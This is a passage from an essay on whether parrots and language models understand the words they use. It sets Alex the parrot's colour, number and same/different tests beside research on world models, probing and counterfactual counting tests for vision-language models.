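| Videos of training sessions | Alo, Kyaaro | Learned nothing |
| One trainer names and handles the object | Griffin | Said no labels in 50 sessions, then used them after two or three model/rival sessions |
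| Alex as the model, with no swapping of roles | Griffin | Learned two labels in about twice the usual time |
| Two people recite words with almost nothing to refer to | Alex | Learned to recite the words but not to use them |

The last row is the most useful for the stochastic parrot claim. The trainers taught Alex to answer "Say number?" with a string of eight words adapted from Korean number words. He ignored them until they added a sheet of paper with the numerals 1 to 8, which he could not yet read. After nine months he could recite the string, but he could not match its words to a row of eight objects or use the first three words for three things, even when his trainers showed him how. The same bird could therefore parrot some words and use others to answer questions about objects. The training had given the rote words almost no connection to objects, and Alex did not learn one later.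 This was one bird learning one string, though, and a word may be harder to separate from a long sequence than to learn as a single label.

### One object, several questions

Pepperberg (2020) reports in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* that, quite early in his training, Alex could answer questions about the colour, shape, material and name of objects, including ones new to him.

Suppose a trainer shows Alex a green wooden triangle he has never seen and asks, "What color?" Alex has to work out that the question is about colour, narrow his labels down to the colour words, choose the one that fits the object, and say it. If the trainer then asks "What shape?", "green" is wrong, even though the object is the same.

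If Alex had linked each object to a single word, he would have given the same answer to both questions about it. Linking each question to a single word would have produced the same answer for every object. He could in principle have memorised an answer for each pairing of a question with an object, but seven colours and five shapes already make 35 kinds of coloured shape, and he would have had no memorised answer for a new object.

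A sceptic could explain Alex's answers by more flexible associations, such as saying "green" when he hears "color" and sees something green. These would also work for the new triangle. But they would require him to respond to features rather than whole objects, and to switch between features according to the question, which is most of what Pepperberg means by understanding the labels. She adds that once her birds grasp reference, they immediately treat a new colour word as belonging to the category "color". This is weaker evidence if trainers asked "What color?" while teaching the word, as they often do.

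An animal that knows an object's name may not understand the words in it. A dog named Whisky could fetch toys by name, including some whose names contained a colour, such as "blue dice". In *Depths and limits of spontaneous categorization in a family dog*, her owner asked her to bring "yellow" or another colour from eight of these toys. She chose correctly in 3 of 13 trials, about what guessing would give, before the researchers stopped the test because she was distressed. She may have learned "blue dice" as a single sound for a single toy. But all three correct choices were blue or yellow, the colours dogs see best, so a fairer test would leave out red and green.

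It would have been harder to cue Alex by accident than the horse Clever Hans. Hans only needed a cue for when to stop tapping, but a cue for Alex would have had to pick out one word from a repertoire of about 70, which is difficult to do unintentionally with a facial expression. Pepperberg also mixed topics within a session, so her birds had to choose from everything they could say, and neither bird nor listener could expect a colour word, as they could if the whole session were about colour. A listener who can see a green object might still hear a mumble as "green", so the person who scores the answers should not be able to see the object.

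### The dispute over "wait"

It is harder to say what a word means to a bird when the word does not name an object. In a study of self-control, an experimenter put a less-liked food within Griffin's reach, said "wait" with a hand gesture, and backed away holding a better food. Griffin got the better food if he waited. Other researchers described "wait" as a trained command, like telling a dog to stay.

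Pepperberg objected in 2022 that nobody had trained Griffin to wait, according to the summary by Brucks, Petelle and colleagues (2023) in *On the role of training in delay of gratification paradigms*. In her view, he had heard the word "wait" in daily life, for example while his cooked grain cooled on a table he could not reach, and had come to understand the concept.

Brucks and colleagues replied that repeatedly hearing a word before delayed food will create an association, whether or not anyone intends it as training. They also said that the word could be a command even though Griffin was free to stop waiting whenever he liked. As a command, "wait" means "don't move towards the tempting food", while as a concept it means "hold back, because something better may come". They argued that nobody could tell whether the command had developed into the concept, because nobody had recorded how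 Griffin learned the word. They still called his self-control remarkable.

They are right that Griffin's history cannot settle the question, but a new test could help. The experimenter could show him two equally poor foods and say "wait". A bird obeying a command should still hold back, while one that understands what waiting is for should eat right away. Brucks and colleagues gave the parrots in their own study this kind of choice without the word, and those birds did not wait when the second food was no better. Their comparison of methods lists no such trials for Griffin. The test should also separate the word from the gesture, since Griffin may have been responding to the experimenter's hand.

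### What text reveals about colours and places

A model trained only on text has never received a cork for saying "cork". Philosophers call the connection between a word and what it stands for outside language *grounding*, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In referential grounding, something in the model connects to the thing a word stands for. In relational grounding, the relations among words inside the model match the relations among things in the world. A text-only model could acquire relational grounding because what people write about real things contains evidence of how those things are related, and training turns that evidence into stable numerical patterns.

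Colour is a convenient test because its structure is well measured. The CIELAB colour space arranges colours so that the distance between two colours roughly reflects how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared this space with the numbers that text-only models such as Google's BERT (2018) use to represent colour words. The two arrangements partly matched. Larger models matched better than smaller ones, and BERT matched much better than simple statistics on which words occur together.

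A matching arrangement of colour words can place orange between red and yellow without settling what any of the colours looks like. Linking a few of the words to particular colours would help. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 several colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for other colour names. Patel and Pavlick also drew small grids out of text characters and showed models which positions went with a few direction words. The models could then apply related words, such as other compass points, to new grids. The colour result is less convincing than the grid result because many web pages list colour names beside their codes.

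Researchers can also test whether a model encodes where places are and when people lived. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2, Meta's text-only model of 2023, the names of tens of thousands of places and historical figures. They trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates, or each person's year of death, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the name. On names held back from the probes' training, the predictions accounted for 88 to 91 per cent of the variation in coordinates and 79 to 84 per cent of the variation in years of death.

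*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much of this needs a language model. Barenholtz replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words each word tends to appear with. These accounted for about half the variation in both coordinates and dates. The clues were often ordinary word associations. For example, the vectors for places farther east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", and the vectors for southern places were closer to the one for "dengue".

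Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country. Simply predicting the average position of the places in each country accounted for 96 per cent of the variation. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz held back a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the continent's average position, whereas someone with a real map should do much better.

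This is a good reason not to infer a world model from every successful probe. It does not show that the models lack one, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Half of Llama-2's guesses fell within 760 kilometres of the right spot. For the best static vectors the figure was 2,450 kilometres, even though the right place was already identified for them. Barenholtz took these vectors from an existing set that has a separate one for each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to that article and on the other articles it is linked with. Word associations that roughly locate a town are also a form of relational grounding. Probing alone cannot show whether the model uses the information. To test that, an experimenter has to change the information and check whether the model's output changes.

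### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The squares appeared in these lists as 60 arbitrary symbols. The network received no rules or picture of the board, and nothing to indicate that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another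 copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26 per cent of the time. However, the probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed some of the board themselves.

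Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and let the network continue. If Othello-GPT was using this information, its predictions should fit the altered board, and they did. Judged by the altered board, its set of predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions it had made before the change. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Othello-GPT could not have copied the right moves for those boards from a game.

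Simpler linear probes had failed at first, with error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that they had been looking for the wrong thing. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so its code for a black disc changes every turn. Once the researchers looked for "mine" and "yours", linear probes worked. They could flip a disc by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations:

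x′ = x + αp,

where x is the original activation, p is the direction for "mine", and α sets the size of the push. Later studies support a two-step account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises: the network updates the board and then uses it to choose legal moves.

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to *no model*, at least for a network in a small, tidy world. It is much weaker evidence about *no reference*. The list of moves completely determines the board, so the network can reconstruct the board without contact with anything outside the list, whereas ordinary text leaves far more undetermined about what it describes.

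### A map that gets lost

Good predictions can also come from a poor model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time because the columns are rarely full.

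"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed a stricter test of whether a model has a coherent map. If two routes lead to the same place, the model should allow the same next steps after both. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. Nearly all the models' predicted turns were legal, but even the best model, trained on random routes, failed the same-place test about half the time. A map reconstructed from its directions included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A model trained only on shortest routes handled detours especially badly. When the researchers replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn the model ranked as least likely, the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99 to 6 per cent.

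GPT-4 showed a similar inconsistency in their puzzles about seating three people. It solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating two sets of clues alike when both left the same seatings possible.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the taxi model trained on random routes and found a good map after all. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from its activations at least nine times in ten. When they replaced the code for the taxi's position with the code for another intersection near the goal, the model chose the right move for the new position in 93 per cent of cases. Using the codes of random intersections worked only 8 per cent of the time. The network also represented the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this representation, the taxi still made legal turns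 but seldom reached distant goals.

On their account, the model sometimes loses track of its current position. It fits more than 4,500 intersections into a limited set of numbers, so their codes overlap. Training almost never included trips that had already run long and were still far from their goal. On such a trip, the signal for the current position fades, and the code for another intersection can become stronger. The mistake is often harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes, but when the legal turns differ, the taxi can turn onto a street that does not exist.

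Vafa and colleagues had considered whether a good map with a few slips could explain their results. They added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and got a much cleaner map than the model's. But the slips that Beckmann and colleagues found cluster on unusual trips, so a comparison with random errors does not rule them out. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success with detours improved less, from 63 to 72 per cent, so a fading position signal probably explains only part of the model's trouble with detours.

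The training routes made a large difference. In the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, the researchers could identify fewer than one intersection in five to the same standard. But those models were trained on fewer routes as well as less varied ones. Vafa and colleagues used 2.9 million shortest routes and 91 million random ones. The Othello comparison has the same problem, because the network trained on tournament games did much worse on the stricter tests but was also trained on far fewer games. It would be useful to know whether variety or quantity matters more, because human writing is selective in much the same way as tournament play.

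### Pictures, nuts and inherited reference

The shape and colour of a mug affect the pixels in a photograph, and the pixels affect a vision-language model's next word. If someone replaces the mug with a shoe, the word should change too. A text-only model has no such link to a particular mug and depends on someone describing it first.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces how this kind of link works inside a network. In the middle layers, attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from elsewhere in its input, gather information about the surroundings and use it to help predict the right word. The same process appeared in dialogue that included images, without any training aimed specifically at grounding. This is evidence against *no reference* for models with image input, though the link is more limited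 than Alex's because a model does not receive the object it names in a photograph. When Alex says "nut" he gets a nut, and when he uses the wrong word he gets something he may not want.

Some philosophers think that even text-only models can refer to things, because they inherit the link between words and things from human writers. The idea comes from Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which someone names a thing, other people learn the name from them, and it passes along a chain of speakers. Most of us refer to Shakespeare this way. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that on this view a speaker can talk about zebras because the word's history leads back to zebras, even if the speaker is badly wrong about what a zebra is. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the text a model learns from has such a history, and that this may be enough to connect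 its words to the world.

A text-only model's words could inherit their reference to things even if the model understood none of the words. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that a program that copies long passages produces meaningful text, as a photocopier does. A program that picks single words at random also produces meaningful words, though probably not meaningful sentences.

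*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. On this view, people link words to things through perception, action and shared practices, and models can only borrow those links or damage them by making things up. This seems to fit a text-only model's use of the word "zebra", but it fits a model with a camera less well, because that model can label a zebra nobody has described.

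Alex's string of Korean-derived words shows why inherited links cannot replace the behavioural tests. Those words also came from people who counted with them, yet Alex could not use them to pick out three corks. Kripke would probably not have counted the recital as reference, because he thought learners must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If he was right, a text-only model's words refer only if the model can have such intentions, and we cannot learn whether it can from the history of its training text.

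## Counting: Alex's number tests and pictures with the wrong number of legs

Number words are a hard test of reference because number does not belong to any single object. A key that stays green can be part of a group of two and later part of a group of five. To use "five" correctly, a speaker has to pick out a collection and attend to how many things are in it, ignoring almost everything else about it. Experimenters can make as many new collections as they like, and anyone can check the answers.

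### Approximate and exact number

Nearly every species that researchers have tested, from fish to bears, has an approximate number sense, according to Pepperberg. It lets an animal choose the larger of two piles if the ratio between them is big enough. In a standard model, the impression that n items make is a noisy value with a spread of

σ = w × n,

where w is a constant for the individual. If w is 0.15, an impression of two items will round to two about 90 per cent of the time, but an impression of five will round to five only about half the time. Exact number knowledge links a symbol to one quantity and no other. A subject that has it can tell eight from nine, and need not get worse as the sets get larger.

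Cardinal knowledge is knowing how many things a number word stands for, and ordinal knowledge is knowing where the word comes in the sequence. A toddler who recites "one, two, three" but hands over a fistful of sweets when asked for three knows some of the order but not the quantities. Animals can also put quantities in order without words for them. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes experiments in which researchers trained monkeys to touch pictures of one to four shapes in ascending order, and pigeons to do the same with shorter lists. Both species could then order pairs of quantities between five and nine, which they had not been trained on. This requires a sense of more and less, which the approximate system can provide.

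### Sets, subsets and sums

Pepperberg taught Alex his number words out of order. He learned "three" and "four" first, then "two" and "five", and finally "six" and "one". Learning them in sequence might have taught him that each word means one more than the last, and she wanted to see whether he would work that out himself. In 1987 she reported that he gave the right number for sets of up to six objects in 78.9 per cent of trials, even when the objects were unfamiliar and lay in no regular pattern.

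He might have done this without counting. People can take in up to about four items at a glance, and can see six as two threes. These shortcuts stop working when the items are mixed with others that share their features, such as white vertical lines among green vertical and white horizontal ones. In 1994 Pepperberg gave Alex a similar problem. Each tray held four groups, such as blue keys, red keys, blue trucks and red trucks, and the question was about only one of them, for example "How many blue key?" Alex got 45 of 54 right (83.3 per cent). Someone who did not know what was on the tray usually confirmed what he had said.

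A bird that listened for the object and ignored the colour would have had to guess between two groups, and would score 45 or better less than once in a million attempts. If Alex had been estimating, his accuracy should also have fallen as the groups got larger, but it did not. Young children who, like Alex, have practised only on uniform sets often give the total for the whole tray.

In eight of his nine errors, Alex gave the right number for a different group on the tray. Pepperberg suggested that he had counted correctly but misunderstood which group she meant. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. If the four groups all differ in number, three of the five possible wrong answers match another group, so a bird picking wrong answers at random would match another group in at least eight of nine errors about 7 per cent of the time.

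In later tests, an experimenter showed Alex a tray with several groups of objects and asked "What color four?", and he had to name the colour of the group of four. He had no training on this task but was slightly more accurate than when he had to say the number. During these tests he kept answering "five" when there was no group of five. When the experimenter then asked what colour five was, he said "none", a word he had learned as the answer when two objects had nothing in common.

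Pepperberg then taught Alex to name the plastic numerals 1 to 6, using the number words he knew but without showing him sets of objects. *Ordinality and inferential abilities of a grey parrot* (2006) describes how she showed him two numerals of different colours, or a numeral and a set of objects, and asked which colour was bigger or smaller. He succeeded without any training on the numerals' order, whereas nonhuman primates have needed hundreds of trials, by Pepperberg's account. The number words could have helped him link numerals to quantities, because he called both the numeral 4 and a set of four things "four". He already knew "bigger" and "smaller" from questions about size.

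In the addition test, an experimenter lifted one cup and then another to show Alex the objects underneath, covered both sets again and asked for the total. Totals ran from zero to six, and the objects varied in size so that their bulk revealed little about their number. With two or three seconds to look at each set, Alex got just under 90 per cent right, excluding 5 + 0, to which he consistently answered "six". When he had 10 to 15 seconds to look, he got this sum right every time. His accuracy over the whole experiment was about 90 per cent.

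In her column for Lafeber, a bird-food company, Pepperberg argued that Alex could take in up to four objects at a glance but needed time to count five. When he could not count, he apparently fell back on "six", the largest number word he had. Adding was not the obstacle, since he added 3 + 2 and 4 + 1 correctly in the short time. But his correct answers of "six" deserve less credit in the short trials where one cup held five or six objects, because the fallback would also have been right for 5 + 1 and 6 + 0.

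Alex failed the sum 0 + 0. On the first four trials he looked at the tray and said nothing, and sometimes he tried to lift the cups. When the experimenters pressed him, he answered "one" on three of the eight trials, and he never said "none" on any of them. Pepperberg's explanation, also in Lafeber, is that Alex could say "none" when a tray of objects lacked a particular quantity, but not when the objects themselves were missing. On this reading, "none" meant something like "nothing here fits your question", and was not yet a number that comes before one. Even so, his silence is evidence that he didn't just say "none" whenever he was stuck.

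Alex died in 2007, before Pepperberg could finish her last addition tests. According to Scientific American's *Alex the Parrot's Posthumous Paper Shows His Mathematical Genius*, he got 9 of 12 right when adding two hidden numerals and 8 of 10 when adding objects under three cups. He was certainly not guessing among eight number words. But with so few trials, 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent.

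### Seven and eight

Alex's most impressive result came from a collaboration that began in 2004 with the developmental psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, who both doubted that animals understand numbers the way children do.

On Carey's account, which *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* summarises, children first learn the number words as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". At about two and a half, a child asked for one fish will hand over one, but will respond to any other number by handing over several. The child then works out "two", "three" and "four" over many months. After that the pace changes, because the child realises that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before it. If v(n) is the quantity that the nth word stands for, then

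v(n + 1) = v(n) + 1,

and the list itself now supplies the meanings of "five", "six" and the rest.

Chimpanzees that learned numerals never made this leap, and each later numeral took them as long to learn as the earlier ones. Alex had also been slow, but that may have been because he found English words hard to pronounce. To test this, Pepperberg and Carey (2012), in *Grey parrot number acquisition*, separated learning to say a number from learning what it means.

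The experimenters first taught Alex to name the numerals 7 and 8 without showing him sets of seven or eight things. He learned "eight" almost at once because he could already say "grate", but "seven" took about a year, mostly because of its "v" (Lafeber). Over roughly two months, they then taught him that 6 is less than 7 and 7 is less than 8. Without more training, he placed both new numerals correctly among the smaller ones. Pepperberg points out in *Inside Dr. Pepperberg’s Lab* that, at this stage, the new numerals could have meant ten or twenty for all he knew. When the experimenters then showed him sets of seven and eight objects, he labelled them correctly on the first trials.

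Before the first trial, nobody had shown Alex which quantity went with either word, so he had none of the pairings that associative learning needs and no earlier answer to repeat. The result makes sense if he had noticed that his words from one to six go up in steps of one and assumed that the steps continue. He had to assume this because "7 comes after 6" does not imply that 7 is exactly one more than 6.

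A bird could get some of the answers right without working out the exact values of "seven" and "eight". Alex knew the exact values of "one" to "six", so any set that fitted none of those words had to be "seven" or "eight". If he saw one of each, he could give the later word to the larger set. Sets of nine or ten would distinguish the two explanations, because only a bird that relied on the order of the words should call ten blocks "eight".

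Something like contamination is also possible with Alex. He had lived for more than 25 years among people who said "seven" and "eight" in front of him, and they must sometimes have been talking about things he could see. He seems unlikely to have learned two exact quantities that way, given how long his ordinary lessons took, but no one has a record of everything he heard.

With only one bird, we also cannot tell which part of his history explains his success. Pepperberg suspects that it was his unusually rich training with symbols. The chimpanzee Sheba had learned symbols only for numbers. Another chimpanzee, Ai, had also learned to label objects and colours, but often had to report everything about a set at once, while Alex had to work out which property a question was about. He also played with the order of sounds, turning "grape" into "grate" and then "grain", which may have made him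 attentive to sequences. Because Alex had all of these experiences, his success shows that a grey parrot can do this, but not what it needs to do so or how many others could.

### Five-legged dogs

Alex's trays could hold any number of keys and blocks, so knowing about keys would not have helped him give the right number. Dogs, however, nearly always have four legs, so a vision-language model that correctly reports four legs in a photograph of a dog may have counted them, or it may have recognised a dog and recalled the usual number. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations with a counterfactual image, a picture altered to contradict common knowledge.

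Earlier tests with such images had often used loaded questions. One test showed a cat smaller than a mouse and asked whether the mouse was smaller than the cat, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They had an image generator add a leg to pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals, discarded the unclear results, and showed the rest to five leading models of early 2025.

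All five models answered every question correctly on a set of unaltered pictures, which also included logos, flags and game boards, but they averaged 2.12 per cent on the animals with an extra leg. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got none of those right, and the best model, GPT-4.1, got 9.5 per cent. Asking the models to check their answers hardly helped. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later that year, made similar mistakes.

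Across the whole benchmark, about three in four answers matched common knowledge. But some of the pictures were hard for people too, who scored from about 45 to 96 per cent under a time limit, so a model's mistake did not always mean it had relied on memory.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made the counting easier. The researchers built 554 pairs of pictures and checked every pair by hand. Each pair had an ordinary picture and a version in which an image editor had changed the number of some part, such as a parrot with four legs, a cottage with three chimneys or a Japanese flag with two red circles. Most of the numbers were small. The main test offered four options, which always included the true number and the usual one.

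The test covered 16 models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. The models averaged 91.6 per cent accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77 per cent of the time. Poor counting alone would have spread the errors over all three wrong options.

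A model that only recalled would score close to 100 per cent on the ordinary pictures and zero on the altered ones, while a model that only looked would do about equally well on both. The average model was roughly halfway between. A high score on the ordinary pictures reveals little by itself. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest, 96.9 per cent, but scored only 47.5 per cent on the altered pictures, well behind Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B at 64.6 per cent.

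The models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when the editor had removed parts, and 22 to 36 per cent of the time when it had added some. Insects and other crawling animals were the hardest category, with 20 per cent correct, and houses the easiest, with 82 per cent. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69 per cent with two parts to 20 per cent with seven or more, so weak counting probably explains some of the errors there. On ordinary pictures, the models did not get worse with larger numbers, which suggests that they were recalling many of those answers too.

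The human scores somewhat overstate how well individuals do. Each score is based on the majority vote of 25 people, and if each voter were right only 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right 98 per cent of the time. The voters had also passed an entry test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect altered pictures. Neither advantage comes close to explaining the gap of 48 percentage points, but a fair comparison would report individual scores and give the models the same ten examples.

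### Attempts to make the models look

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried several ways to get the models to count instead of recall. The table shows how each one changed the average results on altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Models tested | Correct answers | Answers giving the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question says "this animal", not "this parrot" | 16 | almost none | almost none |
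| Everything blurred except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning that some pictures are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning switched on | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Extra attention to the parts to count | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Leaving out the animal's name made no difference, so the models must have been recognising the animal from the picture. Blurring the rest of the picture makes recognition harder, and this helped the models a little. But a leg or a feather can still identify the animal, and stronger blurring could make it unclear whether the legs all belong to one animal. With the warning, the models averaged 53.8 per cent. The warning barely changed people's scores, as one would expect if they were already counting.

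The small effect of reasoning is the least certain of these results. It comes from one run each of four models with public weights, which did not include GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, so it gives little evidence of how the strongest reasoning models would do. In the 2025 experiments by Vo and colleagues, accuracy rose as models reasoned for longer, peaked at about 40 per cent on the questions the researchers analysed, and then fell. OpenAI's o3 wrote no reasoning for 36 per cent of the questions.

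Alex stopped making mistakes on 5 + 0 once he had longer to look. For a model, cropping and enlarging the picture is a better equivalent than a chain of thought, which gives it more time to write but not a closer look. When Vo and colleagues let o4-mini crop and enlarge pictures with image tools, its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time. But it used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions, and its overall score rose by only 1.9 points. A test that required the model to enlarge every picture would show how much a closer look helps.

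### Evidence that the models do not use

At first sight, this is what the stochastic parrot claim predicts. "Dog", "legs" and "four" often appear together in text, and a model that answers "four" when shown a five-legged dog is following that pattern rather than the picture. The label *no reference* fits the number word well in those answers.

It describes the rest of the process less well. The question did not need to name a dog, so the model had to use the picture to recognise one. The model therefore linked the picture to the right animal, but only sometimes to the right number of legs. It got half the altered pictures right, which it could not have done without ever using the picture to count. Guessing among the four options gives 25 per cent, and guessing among the three left after ruling out the usual number gives 33 per cent.

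Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of the models' vision encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for the language network. On the leg-counting pictures, the probes were right 95.26 per cent of the time. The information needed for the correct answer was apparently present, even though the leading models almost never gave that answer.

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason, though. If every picture with an extra leg was edited one more time than the others, the probe may have learned to detect traces of editing. Testing it on pictures that were edited without adding a leg would check for this. A vision encoder may also hold information that never reaches the part of the network that produces the words.

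Alzahrani and colleagues came closer to testing whether the information gets through. In the two models they examined, the attention heads gave 35 and 20 per cent more weight to the parts to be counted when the model answered correctly than when it did not. They then increased that weight artificially, which produced the 3.3-point gain in the table. Since the pictures had not changed, at least some wrong answers came from giving too little weight to information already in the network.

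That gain is small and probably slightly overstated. The researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. They also used boxes that people had drawn around the relevant parts, which showed the model where to look, and finding the parts is a large part of counting them. Most of the errors remained even with this help.

Still, a system that has the evidence and fails to use it differs from one that never had it. People also see what they expect to see, which is why typing errors survive several rounds of proofreading, but this doesn't mean that a proofreader's words refer to nothing. The fairest description of these models is that their number words are connected to the picture, but a strong expectation can easily override that connection. The stochastic parrot claim predicts the expectation but doesn't allow for any connection to the picture.

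### A seven-and-eight test for a model

Alex's tests and the altered pictures put different demands on a subject. None of Alex's trays showed him something that conflicted with what he already knew, and none of the pictures required a model to work out what a new number word meant. An experimenter could create such a conflict for a parrot by adding a bead to a toy that had always had four, and could adapt the number-word problem for a vision-language model by using invented numerals.

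The experimenter would make up six words for the numbers one to six and teach them to the model in mixed order, using pictures of scattered objects. The model would also learn two more words, say "mip" and "zav", without pictures, and only that "mip" comes after the word for six and "zav" comes after "mip". It would then see new pictures of seven, eight, nine and ten objects, each in a fresh session without feedback, and say which of its words applied, if any. The correct answers would be "mip" for seven, "zav" for eight, and neither for nine or ten. Because these models get worse at counting as numbers grow, the experimenter should first check that the model can count the objects in the same pictures in English.

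A model might reply that "mip" could mean any number above six, which would be correct, since the order alone does not determine the number. Alex had no way to raise that objection. The experimenter should therefore ask for the most likely word and record such replies separately from mistakes.

The main confound is that the model can already count, using a number list it learned from millions of texts. Invented words such as "mip" have no meaning for it to recall, but it could treat them as a code for "one" to "eight", count the objects in English and translate the result. Alex had to infer two quantities from the order of his numerals, and so far as anyone knows, he had no other names for those quantities. A model that passed would have shown that it can match a new list to an old one, which is useful but a much smaller step.

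Changing the step between the numbers would help a little. If the six words stood for two, four, six, eight, ten and twelve, "mip" should mean fourteen, while a model that merely matched the words to "one", "two", "three" and so on would answer seven. But the model would still be using arithmetic it had learned elsewhere. To remove the confound, researchers would have to train a new model on text and pictures that contain no number above six, much as the Othello-GPT researchers held back every game with a particular opening. That would mean removing dates, prices and page numbers, and any picture in which a spider's legs could be counted.

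## Same, different and matching by relation

A word such as "bigger" applies only to a comparison, whereas a number word applies to a collection. Pepperberg uses the example of a tennis ball, which is smaller than a basketball but bigger than a golf ball, to explain why animals find relations hard. If the task is to choose the bigger object, an animal that has learned to choose the tennis ball will be right when the other object is a golf ball and wrong when it is a basketball. Colour does not pose this problem, because a red object is red on every trial and an animal can learn to choose it through a single association.

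Many animals rely on absolute properties when they can. According to Pepperberg, pigeons tend to judge brightness by its absolute level, and rhesus monkeys do so for brightness and size, though they may show some grasp of the relation when the items are presented differently. Horses can apply a size rule to new sizes, but only in the direction of their training.

The usual training method makes success hard to interpret. Over many trials, experimenters reward the animal for choosing the bigger object, and then they reverse the rule. An animal could pass both stages by learning "choose this one" and later "avoid this one", without a concept of bigger or smaller.

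Pepperberg could test Alex by asking him questions aloud. He learned to answer "What color bigger?" and "What color smaller?" for three sets of objects, and then answered correctly for sizes outside the training range and for objects with new colours, shapes and materials. Either question could come up on any trial, so a fixed preference for larger or smaller objects would not have worked. The first time someone asked him "What color bigger?" about two objects of equal size, he asked "What's same?" and then answered "none". This single exchange is anecdotal, but he had learned both expressions in earlier experiments that tested relations much more thoroughly.

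### "What's same?" and "What's different?"

The psychologist David Premack, who taught chimpanzees to use symbols, set a high standard for the concept of sameness. An animal had to recognise that two objects share one attribute, such as colour, while they differ in others. Matching one blue card to another was not enough, because an animal can do that when the cards simply look alike. The animal also had to apply the idea to new objects that had nothing in common with the old ones, do the same for "different", and use arbitrary symbols for the two relations. Premack thought that probably only primates could do this, and that apes with some language training would show it most readily.

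Pepperberg designed a test to meet this standard (*Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, 1987). An experimenter showed Alex two objects and asked either "What's same?" or "What's different?" For a yellow rawhide pentagon and a grey wooden pentagon, the answer to "What's same?" was "shape". For a green wooden triangle and a blue one, the answer to "What's different?" was "color". Alex had to name the category, so "green" would have been wrong. He said "mah-mah" for "matter", his word for material, which took nine months to teach.

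Trainers taught Alex the task by the model/rival method, using only objects that were red, green or blue, triangular or square, and made of wood or rawhide. The tests ran from February 1984 to April 1986, with one to four of these questions a week mixed in with questions on other topics. The person who held up the objects had never trained Alex on this task. Pepperberg sat in a corner with her back to Alex and repeated aloud what she heard.

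| Test | Correct on first attempt | Accuracy | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs, similar to the training objects | 69 of 99 | 69.7% | 33% |
| Pairs with unfamiliar objects | 79 of 96 | 82.3% | 33% |
| Pairs with two correct answers | 49 of 55 | 89.1% | 67% |

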